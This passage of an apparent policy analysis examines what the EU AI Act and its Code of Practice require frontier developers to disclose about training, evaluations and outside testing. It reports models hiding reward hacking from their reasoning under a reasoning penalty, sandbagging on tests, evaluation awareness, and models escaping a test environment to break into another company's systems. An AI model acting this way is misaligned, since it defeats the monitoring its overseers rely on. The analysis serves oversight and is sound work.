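| Training that serves as a safety mitigation | A description in the Model Report, and a detailed one on request | Measures 7.3(2) and 10.1 |
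| Training method and data | A high-level description | Measure 7.1(1) |
| Intended behaviour | Principles, priorities and refusal topics | Measure 7.1(4) |
| System prompt | The prompt itself | Measure 7.1(4) |
| Development plans for the next six months | A high-level description | Measure 7.3(4) |
| Reasoning that humans can read less well | Information, if it materially changes the risk | Measure 7.5 |
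| Preference data | No item of its own; the general description of training data covers it | Annex XI, Section 1, point 2(c) |
| Reward models | Not named | None |
| Failed or abandoned training runs | Not named | None |

The last three rows contain much of what an alignment researcher would look for first. Preference data records which of two or more answers raters chose, and a reward model learns from those choices to score new answers. Together they determine which behaviors training reinforces. Two companies could publish identical specifications and still produce very different models if one hired doctors to judge medical answers and the other used whoever was available.

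The AI Office could still ask about these subjects despite the omission. A description of alignment training that left out how the company scored answers would hardly be "detailed", so the Office could reasonably require a description of the reward model under Section 2 of the Annex. The argument is much weaker for failed runs, because they are not part of the finished model's training.

### No measure of alignment

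The Code treats alignment as a matter of systemic risk. Its first appendix lists misalignment with human intent and with human values among the tendencies that can cause such risk, along with power-seeking, harmful resistance to goal modification and "colluding" with other AI models. Every Signatory must assess four risks, whatever its model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

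However, neither the Act nor the Code defines a measure of alignment or a level that a model must reach before release. The European Commission's text requires companies to sort risk into measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and lets them decide whether to include its tendencies too. A company could therefore define its tiers for loss of control entirely by what a model can do unsupervised, without a figure for how often the model disobeys.

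There is a reasonable case for not setting a pass mark for alignment. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it, and UK AISI states that "Alignment is not solved". A fixed score would also tempt companies to train for it. But without one, the AI Office has no figure to cite when it thinks a model's alignment is poor. It would have to argue that the company's methods were behind the state of the art, or that the model did not follow the company's own specification.

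### Google's penalty on written reasoning

An incident that Google disclosed in October 2026 helps test how far these provisions reach. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but does not work.

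According to figures Cheng quotes from Google's safety report, the share of reward hacks left unmentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. If those features track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became about 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about as frequent throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

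This was a small run with a single comparison, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models, but the direction makes sense. A penalty based on written reasoning falls most heavily on the shortcuts the model admits to, so the model can avoid it by no longer admitting them. The run also shows the danger of a crude pass mark, since the model would have scored much better on a test that counted admissions of hacking. Google cited the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

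Probably no provision required Google to disclose this. Google has signed the Code, but its report describes the run as "not part of any production model". Annex XI concerns the documentation of a particular model, and an experiment that contributed nothing to that model is not an adaptation of it.

The Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle may offer a way around this. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an AI evaluation organisation, quotes the Commission's guidelines, under which the lifecycle includes any later development from the same pre-training run. If Google's small run started from the same pre-trained weights as Gemini 4 Argon, it arguably belongs to that model's lifecycle. But the lifecycle determines the period over which a company must keep assessing risk, and does not oblige it to write up every experiment.

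Measure 7.3, point 2 comes closest to requiring disclosure. Signatories must describe the limitations of their safety mitigations, and the European Commission gives the example of training on undesirable behaviour that makes later instances harder to identify. Google observed almost exactly this. However, the duty covers only mitigations that a company has implemented, and Google says its practice is not to penalise reasoning. The best argument for disclosure is that a company that monitors its models' reasoning should explain how easily training can make that reasoning uninformative, though one sentence without figures might be enough.

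Measure 7.5 is a poorer fit, because an experiment that affected no released model hardly changes the risk landscape. Measure 10.1 also requires Signatories to track the key decisions in their risk management, and a decision not to penalise reasoning is probably one of them. The AI Office could ask for the evidence behind that decision, but only if it knew to ask. If Google's Framework ruled out training on reasoning, the accident might also be a breach that the company had to record in its regular review of the Framework. The Code requires Signatories to send the Office the Framework and its updates, but does not mention sending the review.

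The duties are stronger when a similar mistake affects a released model. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes such a case. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It went unnoticed for a long time, but Anthropic reported it publicly. An earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

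These errors were part of the models' own alignment training, so a detailed description under Annex XI should include at least the larger one. Whether it belongs in a Model Report is less certain, because the duty to disclose is weaker for companies that rely less on their models' reasoning to justify release. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on readable reasoning. A company in that position could argue that the error left its case for release intact, whereas one that relied heavily on monitoring reasoning would have to explain how the error weakened its case.

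A company also has to notice such an error before it can document it. Redwood Research suggests that auditing 100 random samples of what the reward function received would probably have caught the larger error. At a rate of 8%, the chance that no sample would show it is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same audit would miss an error that affects 0.01% of samples about 99% of the time. Neither Annex XI nor the Code specifically requires a company to check that training ran as planned, so even a detailed and sincere description may cover the training the company intended rather than the training it ran.

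## What must developers report about evaluations and adversarial testing?

Tests on the finished model can reveal faults that a company's account of its training leaves out. Article 55(1)(a), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, including through adversarial testing, "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

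Section 2, point 1 of Annex XI to the AI Act requires the company to keep on file a detailed description of its evaluation strategies and results. The strategies must include the evaluation criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. In a test of hacking ability, the metric might be the share of challenges the model solves, and the criterion might be the score at which the company would treat the model as dangerous. METR's template for a Framework sketches such a criterion, under which a model reaches a tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

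The Annex doesn't specify whether "limitations" means those of the model or those of the test, so a careful provider would cover both. An official would probably learn more from the test's limitations, since a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability if the test was too short or the tools were broken.

Point 2 calls for a description of the measures for conducting adversarial testing, which a company could supply by describing its red team without revealing what the team found. But Article 55 requires documentation of the testing itself, and point 1 requires evaluation results. The Code is clearer for Signatories because it lists red-teaming as one method of model evaluation, so the same reporting rules apply to it as to any other test.

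### The four risks that every Signatory must assess

The Annex does not list the dangers that a company must test for. Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter defines the four "specified systemic risks" that Signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model helps someone carry out an attack or cause an accident;
- loss of control: people can no longer direct or stop the model, for example because it copies itself or resists changes to its goals;
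- cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks that their model might pose, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

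For weapons and cyberattacks, the definitions include making an attack much easier or much more damaging. A test score alone cannot establish that, because the company also needs to know what the same people could do with a search engine or an older model. Researchers study this with uplift trials, in which one group works with the model and a comparable group works without it.

Loss of control needs different tests because it depends on what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. Measure 3.2 therefore covers capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as the tools available to the model) and effects. Its example methods include question sets, benchmarks, uplift studies, simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a fault in order to study it. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, since a fixed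 benchmark measures only what its designers thought of.

### What makes a test rigorous

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code's glossary suggests how a company could demonstrate each of them.

Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test. A company can support it with large samples, repeated runs, close inspection of the model's outputs and precautions to keep test questions out of the training data. If a model solves 40% of 50 tasks, for example, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 for 500 tasks. A company comparing two models on the smaller test could easily mistake a chance difference for progress.

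An evaluation has external validity if its results are a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. The glossary suggests documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. External validity is harder to achieve for the most dangerous abilities, because no company can let volunteers build a real weapon to see whether the model helps.

Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company could show this by securely giving the AI Office its test data, code and elicitation methods. It could instead rely on peer review, a third party's successful repeat of the test, or public tools, so the Office does not automatically receive everything it would need to rerun a test.

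These standards apply to the full risk assessment that a Signatory carries out at least before placing a model on the market. Lighter tests during development need not meet them. METR's template proposes running these lighter tests at several points, including every doubling of effective compute.

### Bringing out what the model can do

A model can score badly because testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which is the technical work of bringing out a model's full abilities. Its examples include allowing more computation per answer, adding tools and supporting software, improving the prompts and fine-tuning the model.

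The number of attempts alone can greatly change an evaluation result. Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in five. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A company could truthfully report either 20% or 67%. The 67% figure is the better guide when a hacker can easily retry, and the 20% figure is better for a task where the first mistake is fatal.

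The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published practices with Appendix 3.2. One entry records flexible limits on how much text a model could generate in cyber tests, and results over five attempts in weapons tests. The Appendix does not set a number of attempts or a limit on generated text.

It does set two minimum standards. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios, and the setting in which people are expected to use the model. Under the first standard, how hard a company must test depends on the scenarios it chooses. A company that imagines a lone amateur can justify simple prompts, while one that imagines a well-funded group has to test with skilled engineers and probably fine-tuning. Leaving out fine-tuning would be hard to justify for a model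 with downloadable weights, because anyone with the skill and hardware can do it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code's definition of deception includes a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk.

Suppose a model could solve 60% of the tasks in a weapons test but deliberately fails half of those. It scores 30%, the same as a weaker model that can solve only 30%. To tell the two apart, testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, change the setting so that it looks less like a test, or fine-tune the model on a few correct answers to similar tasks. If fine-tuning raises its score to nearly 60%, the model probably had the ability all along, because so little training is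 unlikely to have taught it.

None of these checks is conclusive. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and realistic settings are hard to build. Fine-tuning might also fail to bring out a hidden ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", but lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

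A Signatory has to describe its elicitation in the Model Report. Since the rule on deception is part of the elicitation standard, that description should also cover the checks for sandbagging. The Code does not require proof that a model performed as well as it could, which no current method could provide with certainty. But if a company reported a reassuringly low score without checking for sandbagging, the AI Office would have good reason to question it.

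### Testers, access and time

Appendix 3.4 requires teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A relevant PhD, equivalent experience, authorship of a recognised evaluation method for the risk, or three years of work in a directly relevant field would indicate this. These indications apply to the team as a whole, so a virologist can supply the knowledge of the risk while an engineer supplies the technical skill.

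The team needs adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Without access to that version, the team may measure only how often the model refuses, and an attacker who got past the refusals could find the model much more capable than the company reported. The team must also receive relevant information, such as the system prompt and past results.

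The Appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of how much time is appropriate for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. This covers designing or adapting the tests, fixing faults, running the tests and analysing the results. The Appendix does not specify how much of that time the team must spend on the exact version that goes on the market. A company could do most of the work on an earlier version, but it would have to account for any later training that changed the results.

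Teams also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that artificially lower the scores. The same standards for access and time apply to outside testers.

### What goes into the Model Report

Measure 7.3, point 1 determines what the AI Office learns from all this without having to ask. The Signatory must provide:

- a description of how it identified risks, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and the results of its work on how harm could come about;
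- an estimate of each systemic risk, with a comparison between the model with its safeguards and the fully elicited model;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of the tasks and of how the company ran the tests, scored them and elicited the model;
- comparisons with human baselines where applicable, and across model versions and test settings;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any particular runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk;
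- the access and resources that internal and external testers had;
- a justification for any claim that the model is at least as safe as an earlier one, if the company relies on that claim to reduce its duties.

The word "all" means that a company that ran a test in three settings cannot report only the most reassuring result if the others are relevant. But the company initially decides which results are relevant, and an official who does not know about a test is unlikely to challenge its omission.

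The risk estimate can be much vaguer than the results behind it. Measure 3.4 accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate", so a report might give a benchmark result to one decimal place but describe the risk in one word. When experts disagree, it is usually about how much risk the results imply, so the assumptions and risk modelling in the first item deserve as much attention as the results.

A provider that has not signed the chapter, such as Meta, must instead provide the description required by Annex XI, which does not mention human baselines or samples of the model's outputs.

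### What five samples can show

The Code requires the random samples so that officials can interpret the results independently. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, n independent random samples have a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of including it at least once. Five samples therefore have a 4.9% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in five samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
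|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

Five samples are therefore useful for spotting common faults. An official would almost certainly notice if the model refused half the tasks, or if a broken tool stopped it from finishing most of them. The samples also give a sense of the tasks themselves, which a score cannot.

Five runs reveal very little about rare behaviour. Even if none of them shows a model deceiving its user, the true rate of deception could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Rare behaviour matters because companies run their models so often. Something that happens in 1% of runs would happen about 10,000 times in a million runs.

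Twenty evaluations with five samples each would yield 100 samples, which together would have a 63% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 1% of outputs. That figure holds only if the behaviour is equally common in every evaluation, and a dangerous tendency may well appear in just one kind of task.

The Signatory's duty to provide more samples on request is therefore important. The Code calls for "a sufficiently large number" without giving a figure, so the AI Office could base the number on the rate it wants to detect. For example, it could ask for 299 samples to look for something that happens once in a hundred runs. The Office could also make a formal request for information.

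More samples would not solve every problem. The company draws them, and the Code prescribes no procedure for officials to confirm that the draw was random. Reading 299 records of an AI agent that worked for hours would also take a lot of work, though another model could do a first pass. A sandbagged run may also look just like a genuine failure, however many runs an official reads.

### The biology tests for Claude Mythos 5.2

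System cards, the public reports that developers release with their models, give some idea of how companies meet these standards, but they are not Model Reports, which may contain more. Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

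For biology, the main question was whether Mythos 5.2 had reached Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, and Anthropic concluded that it had not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous version, describes the threshold as the point at which a model could give a well-resourced team the extremely specialised expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision and quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card.

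| What a Model Report must cover | What the published results include |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths |
| Scoring | Graders gave reports a composite score; none has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility |
| Comparison with unaided people | 13 of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second stated that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model |
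| Comparison with other models | Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Elicitation | Teams reported significant operational problems, which did not necessarily stem from the model's abilities |

This is a useful amount of detail, and some of it is unflattering to the model. The card also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Such a finding helps an official understand the low feasibility scores better than another benchmark figure would.

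The comparison with unaided people is weaker because it relies on participants' opinions and graders' estimates, not measurements of a group that worked without the model. The groups were also small, so the 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 16 runs from about 54% to 96%. The operational problems also raise a concern about elicitation, because the teams might have done better with working tools, and the AI Office could reasonably ask how much better.

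Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, contained a more direct comparison. It covered expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and several automated tests. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card, average scores in the virology uplift trial ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the new model working as an agent. Participants with the new model averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. On an automated virology test, the new model scored 0.574 against an expert baseline of 0.221.

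That last result shows why a high score alone cannot settle the question. A model can beat experts on virology questions and still plan badly. MCNAIR found that most of Anthropic's case on Mythos 5.1 was based on failures of strategic judgement and expert-level ideas in red-teaming exercises. Human judges are probably the best available way to assess these qualities, but their ratings are harder to reproduce than an automated score because another panel might be more generous.

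The published results also leave the criterion unclear. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic should explain what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden advance beforehand. This bears on the "evaluation criteria" in Annex XI, because without a standard set in advance, an official cannot tell whether worse results would have changed the company's decision. A single cut-off score might be too crude for a judgement that draws on many kinds of evidence, but a company could describe in advance the pattern of results that would change its decision.

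### "State of the art" without agreed tests

Developers have no agreed protocol for most of the four specified risks, although Article 55 is written as if standardised, state-of-the-art protocols exist. They choose their own tasks, graders and thresholds, which makes their results hard to compare. Annex XI accommodates this by allowing "other evaluation methodologies" as well as public protocols. Developers also have a good reason to keep some tests private, since a model may learn the answers to published questions during training.

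The Code's glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice". A company that only copies its rivals' tests could therefore fall short of the state of the art. The definition does not specify who decides what counts as the forefront, and experts may disagree. METR based its template largely on the Code but states that it does not believe the template is state-of-the-art.

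The Code's recitals accept a less advanced evaluation method if it can conclusively rule out a risk, so a company need not run an expensive uplift trial on a model that fails basic biology questions. After release, a material improvement in evaluation methods can be grounds for updating the Model Report under Measure 7.6 if it undermines the case that the risk is acceptable.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that decisions about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing shape a model's safety profile, yet nobody compels providers to disclose them as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The criticism is slightly too strong for Signatories, who must track key decisions under Measure 10.1, record why they relied on a particular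 state-of-the-art method, and supply both on request. But they don't have to describe these choices in a common form, so the AI Office would still struggle to compare companies' decisions about when to stop testing.

A harmonised standard could provide that common form and, unlike the Code, a presumption of conformity. The Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by July 2025. Its 2023 request to the European standards bodies concerned high-risk AI systems, and delays to those standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. A standard for evaluating the most advanced models could easily take as long to write, and the methods may change in the meantime. Signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the Code's provisions, but these do not carry the same legal presumption.

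The AI Office is still gathering expert views on some methods. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the Office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on the state of the art in embedded evaluations, in which outside testers work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. There is no official protocol for checking test results, so if the Office challenged a company's testing today, the two sides would have to argue from research papers, competitors' practice and expert opinion.

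## Who outside the company tests the model, and what do they report?

Outside testing is especially valuable because there is no official protocol for checking a company's results. As a rule, Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter requires a Signatory to run its own evaluations and also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model as part of the full risk assessment before release. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. A company that sent its model to a biosecurity group would still need outsiders to test it for cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

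### The two exceptions

A Signatory does not need outside testers for a particular risk if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted earlier model. A new flagship model will rarely qualify, because the exception allows only minor increases in capability.

The second exception is for a company that tries to appoint qualified evaluators and fails. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how much larger the safety margin should be.

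The Code's examples suggest what "early" means. A call for evaluators lasting 20 business days, followed by 20 business days of testing, takes eight weeks, and the company also has to negotiate a contract. If it began looking for them a month before release, it could hardly blame a lack of outside testing on a shortage of evaluators.

This exception also makes it harder to decide how qualified evaluators should be. Stricter requirements should improve the tests, but they leave fewer organisations to choose from, so a company can more easily claim that it found nobody suitable.

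### Who counts as independent and qualified

Under the Code's glossary, an independent external evaluator does not depend financially, operationally or managerially on the Signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the Signatory's control, with protections including contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

A fee does not necessarily make an organisation financially dependent on a developer, and the Code does not set a share of income at which it would. Under any sensible reading, an organisation that earned most of its revenue from one developer would be dependent, but one that earned a tenth of its revenue that way might not be.

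The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that an AI company should not own or govern the evaluators that work inside it, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. The letter recommends AEF-1, the Forum's fuller standard for independent evaluations.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 still has large gaps. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and its rules let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.

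The Code's definition has some of the same gaps. It concerns dependence on the Signatory, so it does not clearly exclude an evaluator whose main donor holds shares in the company or whose owner is a rival. A "suitable" conflict-of-interest policy should cover both cases, but the Code does not list what such a policy must contain.

Bak-Coleman also argues that an evaluator may soften its findings in the hope of being invited to test the next model. This is a serious problem for the Code because Signatories choose their own evaluators before release. A ban on payment for favourable results does not remove the incentive, since the reward is future work.

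A qualified evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, as well as technical skill and experience in model evaluation. It must also have appropriate information security and agree to protect any confidential business information it needs. The experience requirement could make it hard for new organisations to enter the field, which matters when there are few evaluators.

### Access before and after release

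The Code has separate rules for the evaluators a company appoints before release and for those who study the model once it is on the market.

| Subject | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The company appoints evaluators and explains its choice to the AI Office | The company publishes criteria for judging applications |
| Model versions | Adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | The most capable version on the market, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards |
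| Chains of thought | Where appropriate | For both versions, if available |
| Cost of access | No rule | Free |
| Test inputs and outputs | The company may not store or analyse them without permission | The company may use results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train on the inputs or outputs without permission |
| Retaliation | No express rule | No legal or technical retaliation, subject to conditions |
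| Delay to publication | No time limit | Normally at most 30 business days |

Under the pre-release rule on storing test data, companies that routinely log everything sent to their models have to turn logging off for the evaluator or ask for permission. The rule helps keep the evaluator's questions out of later training.

Evaluators may still get less access than they need. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They criticise the Code for requiring "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. A company can argue that even the Code's own examples of access are not appropriate for a particular test, and an evaluator who disagrees has no fixed minimum to cite.

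The rules on access after release are more definite. The Signatory must give access to an "adequate number" of evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe or safer for the risk in question. It can provide access through an API (an interface for other software), on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. It may let fewer people use the version with the fewest safeguards and set stricter security for it.

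The ban on retaliation protects evaluators who:

- do not intentionally disrupt the service without permission;
- do not intentionally access or use confidential user data unlawfully, and limit and delete any they come across;
- do not intentionally endanger public safety or security;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

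A company would break this commitment if it sued such an evaluator or blocked its account over an unflattering paper. It could still refuse to work with the evaluator again, because that is neither legal nor technical retaliation, so the Code does little to address Bak-Coleman's worry about future access.

The 30 business days, or about six weeks, begin when the company learns of the findings, so evaluators can start the period early by sending their results before they finish writing the paper. The company may delay publication for longer only if this is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. Publishing a reliable method for getting weapons instructions out of a model would clearly do so.

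Appendix 3.5 gives neither protection to evaluators who test a model before release, so they must negotiate for both in their contracts. This is a weakness in the Code, because their findings could still change the decision to release.

### What goes into the Model Report

Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report must include or link to any available reports by the external evaluators and any reports from independent security reviews. The company does not have to endorse the conclusions, and the evaluators keep control over publication. If outsiders tested the model, the company must use the qualification criteria to explain its choice of at least one of them. If none did, it must explain how it met the conditions for one of the two exceptions.

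The company has to attach outside evaluators' reports only if they are "available." Appendix 3.5 requires outsiders to run tests but not to write a report, so an evaluator could present its findings only in a meeting. The company would still have to include all relevant evaluation results, but the AI Office would get them in the company's words. Confidentiality terms can also prevent the company from attaching a written report.

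The company must either describe the access and resources it gave external evaluators or arrange for the evaluators to send this information to the AI Office themselves when it submits the Model Report. The second option is more reliable, since a company might describe a week of API access as adequate when the evaluator had asked for a month.

Measure 7.4 does not cover the work of evaluators who get access after release. The company may still have to update the Model Report if their findings seriously undermine its argument that the risk is acceptable.

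### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

The AI Office has started to work out what "qualified" and "independent" should mean in practice. At an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, it proposed a system for scoring external evaluators on both. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, summarises the discussion. The experts gave positive feedback but raised concerns, asked for parts of the scoring system to be clearer, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence.

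Independence is awkward to score because the Code treats it as a condition that an evaluator either meets or does not. If the Office added up the points, an evaluator that depends on the company could make up for it by being very skilled, which the Code does not allow. A minimum score for each criterion would avoid this.

The workshop did not settle the requirements. The Office says its response to the participants reflects its current views, which may change as the field develops. The system also covers only evaluators that companies engage. In its June call for participants, the European Commission excluded the Act's scientific panel and the experts it may appoint for its own evaluations.

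Even provisional criteria could influence companies, since a Signatory has to explain its choice of evaluator to the office that designed the scores. Their effect on a provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, is less certain. The European Commission bases the role of external evaluators on Article 55(1)(b) of the Act, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk but does not mention external evaluators, so Meta could argue that good internal tests are enough.

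### How much outside testing companies have allowed

In most outside testing, evaluators have used an API to run a saved version of a model, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Some have also received versions with fewer safeguards. The Code accepts only two reasons for going without outside evaluators, but the paper quotes looser policies from three companies that have signed it. Anthropic and Google provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

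Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. A developer that gets a worrying result that late has to delay the launch or find a quick fix. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone cannot assess.

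Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside AI companies as an embedded evaluator. But the first embedded assessment supports the argument. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Testing the model through an API could hardly have revealed them.

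The second assessment, at OpenAI in July and August, was more limited. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

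Both visits were shorter than the 20 business days the Code gives as an example for most evaluations. The comparison is imperfect because neither visit was a standard pre-release test. One was a pilot and the other was an incident investigation.

A much larger project began that November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with three for METR's pilot at Anthropic. The team will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or their successors' during training, testing and internal use. Its access has agreed limits, which OpenAI allows it to explain publicly.

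This project could provide unusually good evidence on loss of control, but OpenAI would still need outside tests for the other three specified risks. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies, which should help Apollo find problems, but a scoring system would have to distinguish a long working relationship from operational dependence.

### The call for input on embedded evaluation

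These projects are voluntary. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to embedded evaluators, but the Code does not mention them. In its November call for proposals, the European Commission asked experts what such evaluations should look like. Its questions include:

- whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that the company uses only internally;
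- whether they should stay permanently or visit at intervals;
- who should settle disputes over widening an assessment;
- when a company may redact or delay a report;
- whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade evaluators publicly.

The call cites three proposals as examples. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would state whether any redactions affected their conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This approach would fit the Code well because a Model Report must already include the company's argument that the risk is acceptable.

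Evaluators with permanent access would see more trade secrets, some by accident, and might become reluctant to criticise people they work beside every day. The European Commission asks whether to rotate individual evaluators and impose cooling-off periods. Both would help protect independence, but a team that rotates its evaluators would lose some of the inside knowledge that makes embedded evaluation useful.

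The AI Office has not decided whether to expect embedded evaluations from Signatories. It might not need to amend the Code to expect them, since the Code already requires state-of-the-art evaluations and the January 2027 workshop will discuss the state of the art in embedded ones. Companies could argue that a method tried so few times is still experimental.

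## How must a developer justify its mitigations and its decision to release?

Once a company has its own test results and those of outside evaluators, it has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. The European Commission's Safety and Security chapter prescribes the steps but lets the company choose how much risk is acceptable. The company writes its criteria into its Framework, estimates the model's risks, allows for error in those estimates, and may proceed only if the risks still meet the criteria. It then justifies the decision in the Model Report.

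### Setting the criteria

Measure 4.1 requires the Framework to define systemic risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. For any other systemic risk, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and must include at least one that the model has not reached.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework, defines three tiers of capability for cyber offence. A Tier 1 model gives about as much help as public resources, or material help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model lets small organisations scale up their operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack from a one-line goal.

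Two engineers could easily disagree about what counts as reasonably hardened. The example tier in METR's template, based on challenges that take an expert eight hours, is much easier to measure but less directly tied to real damage. OpenAI compares its models with test scores chosen in advance, but makes the final decision through "a holistic judgment". The version it sends to the AI Office may contain those scores.

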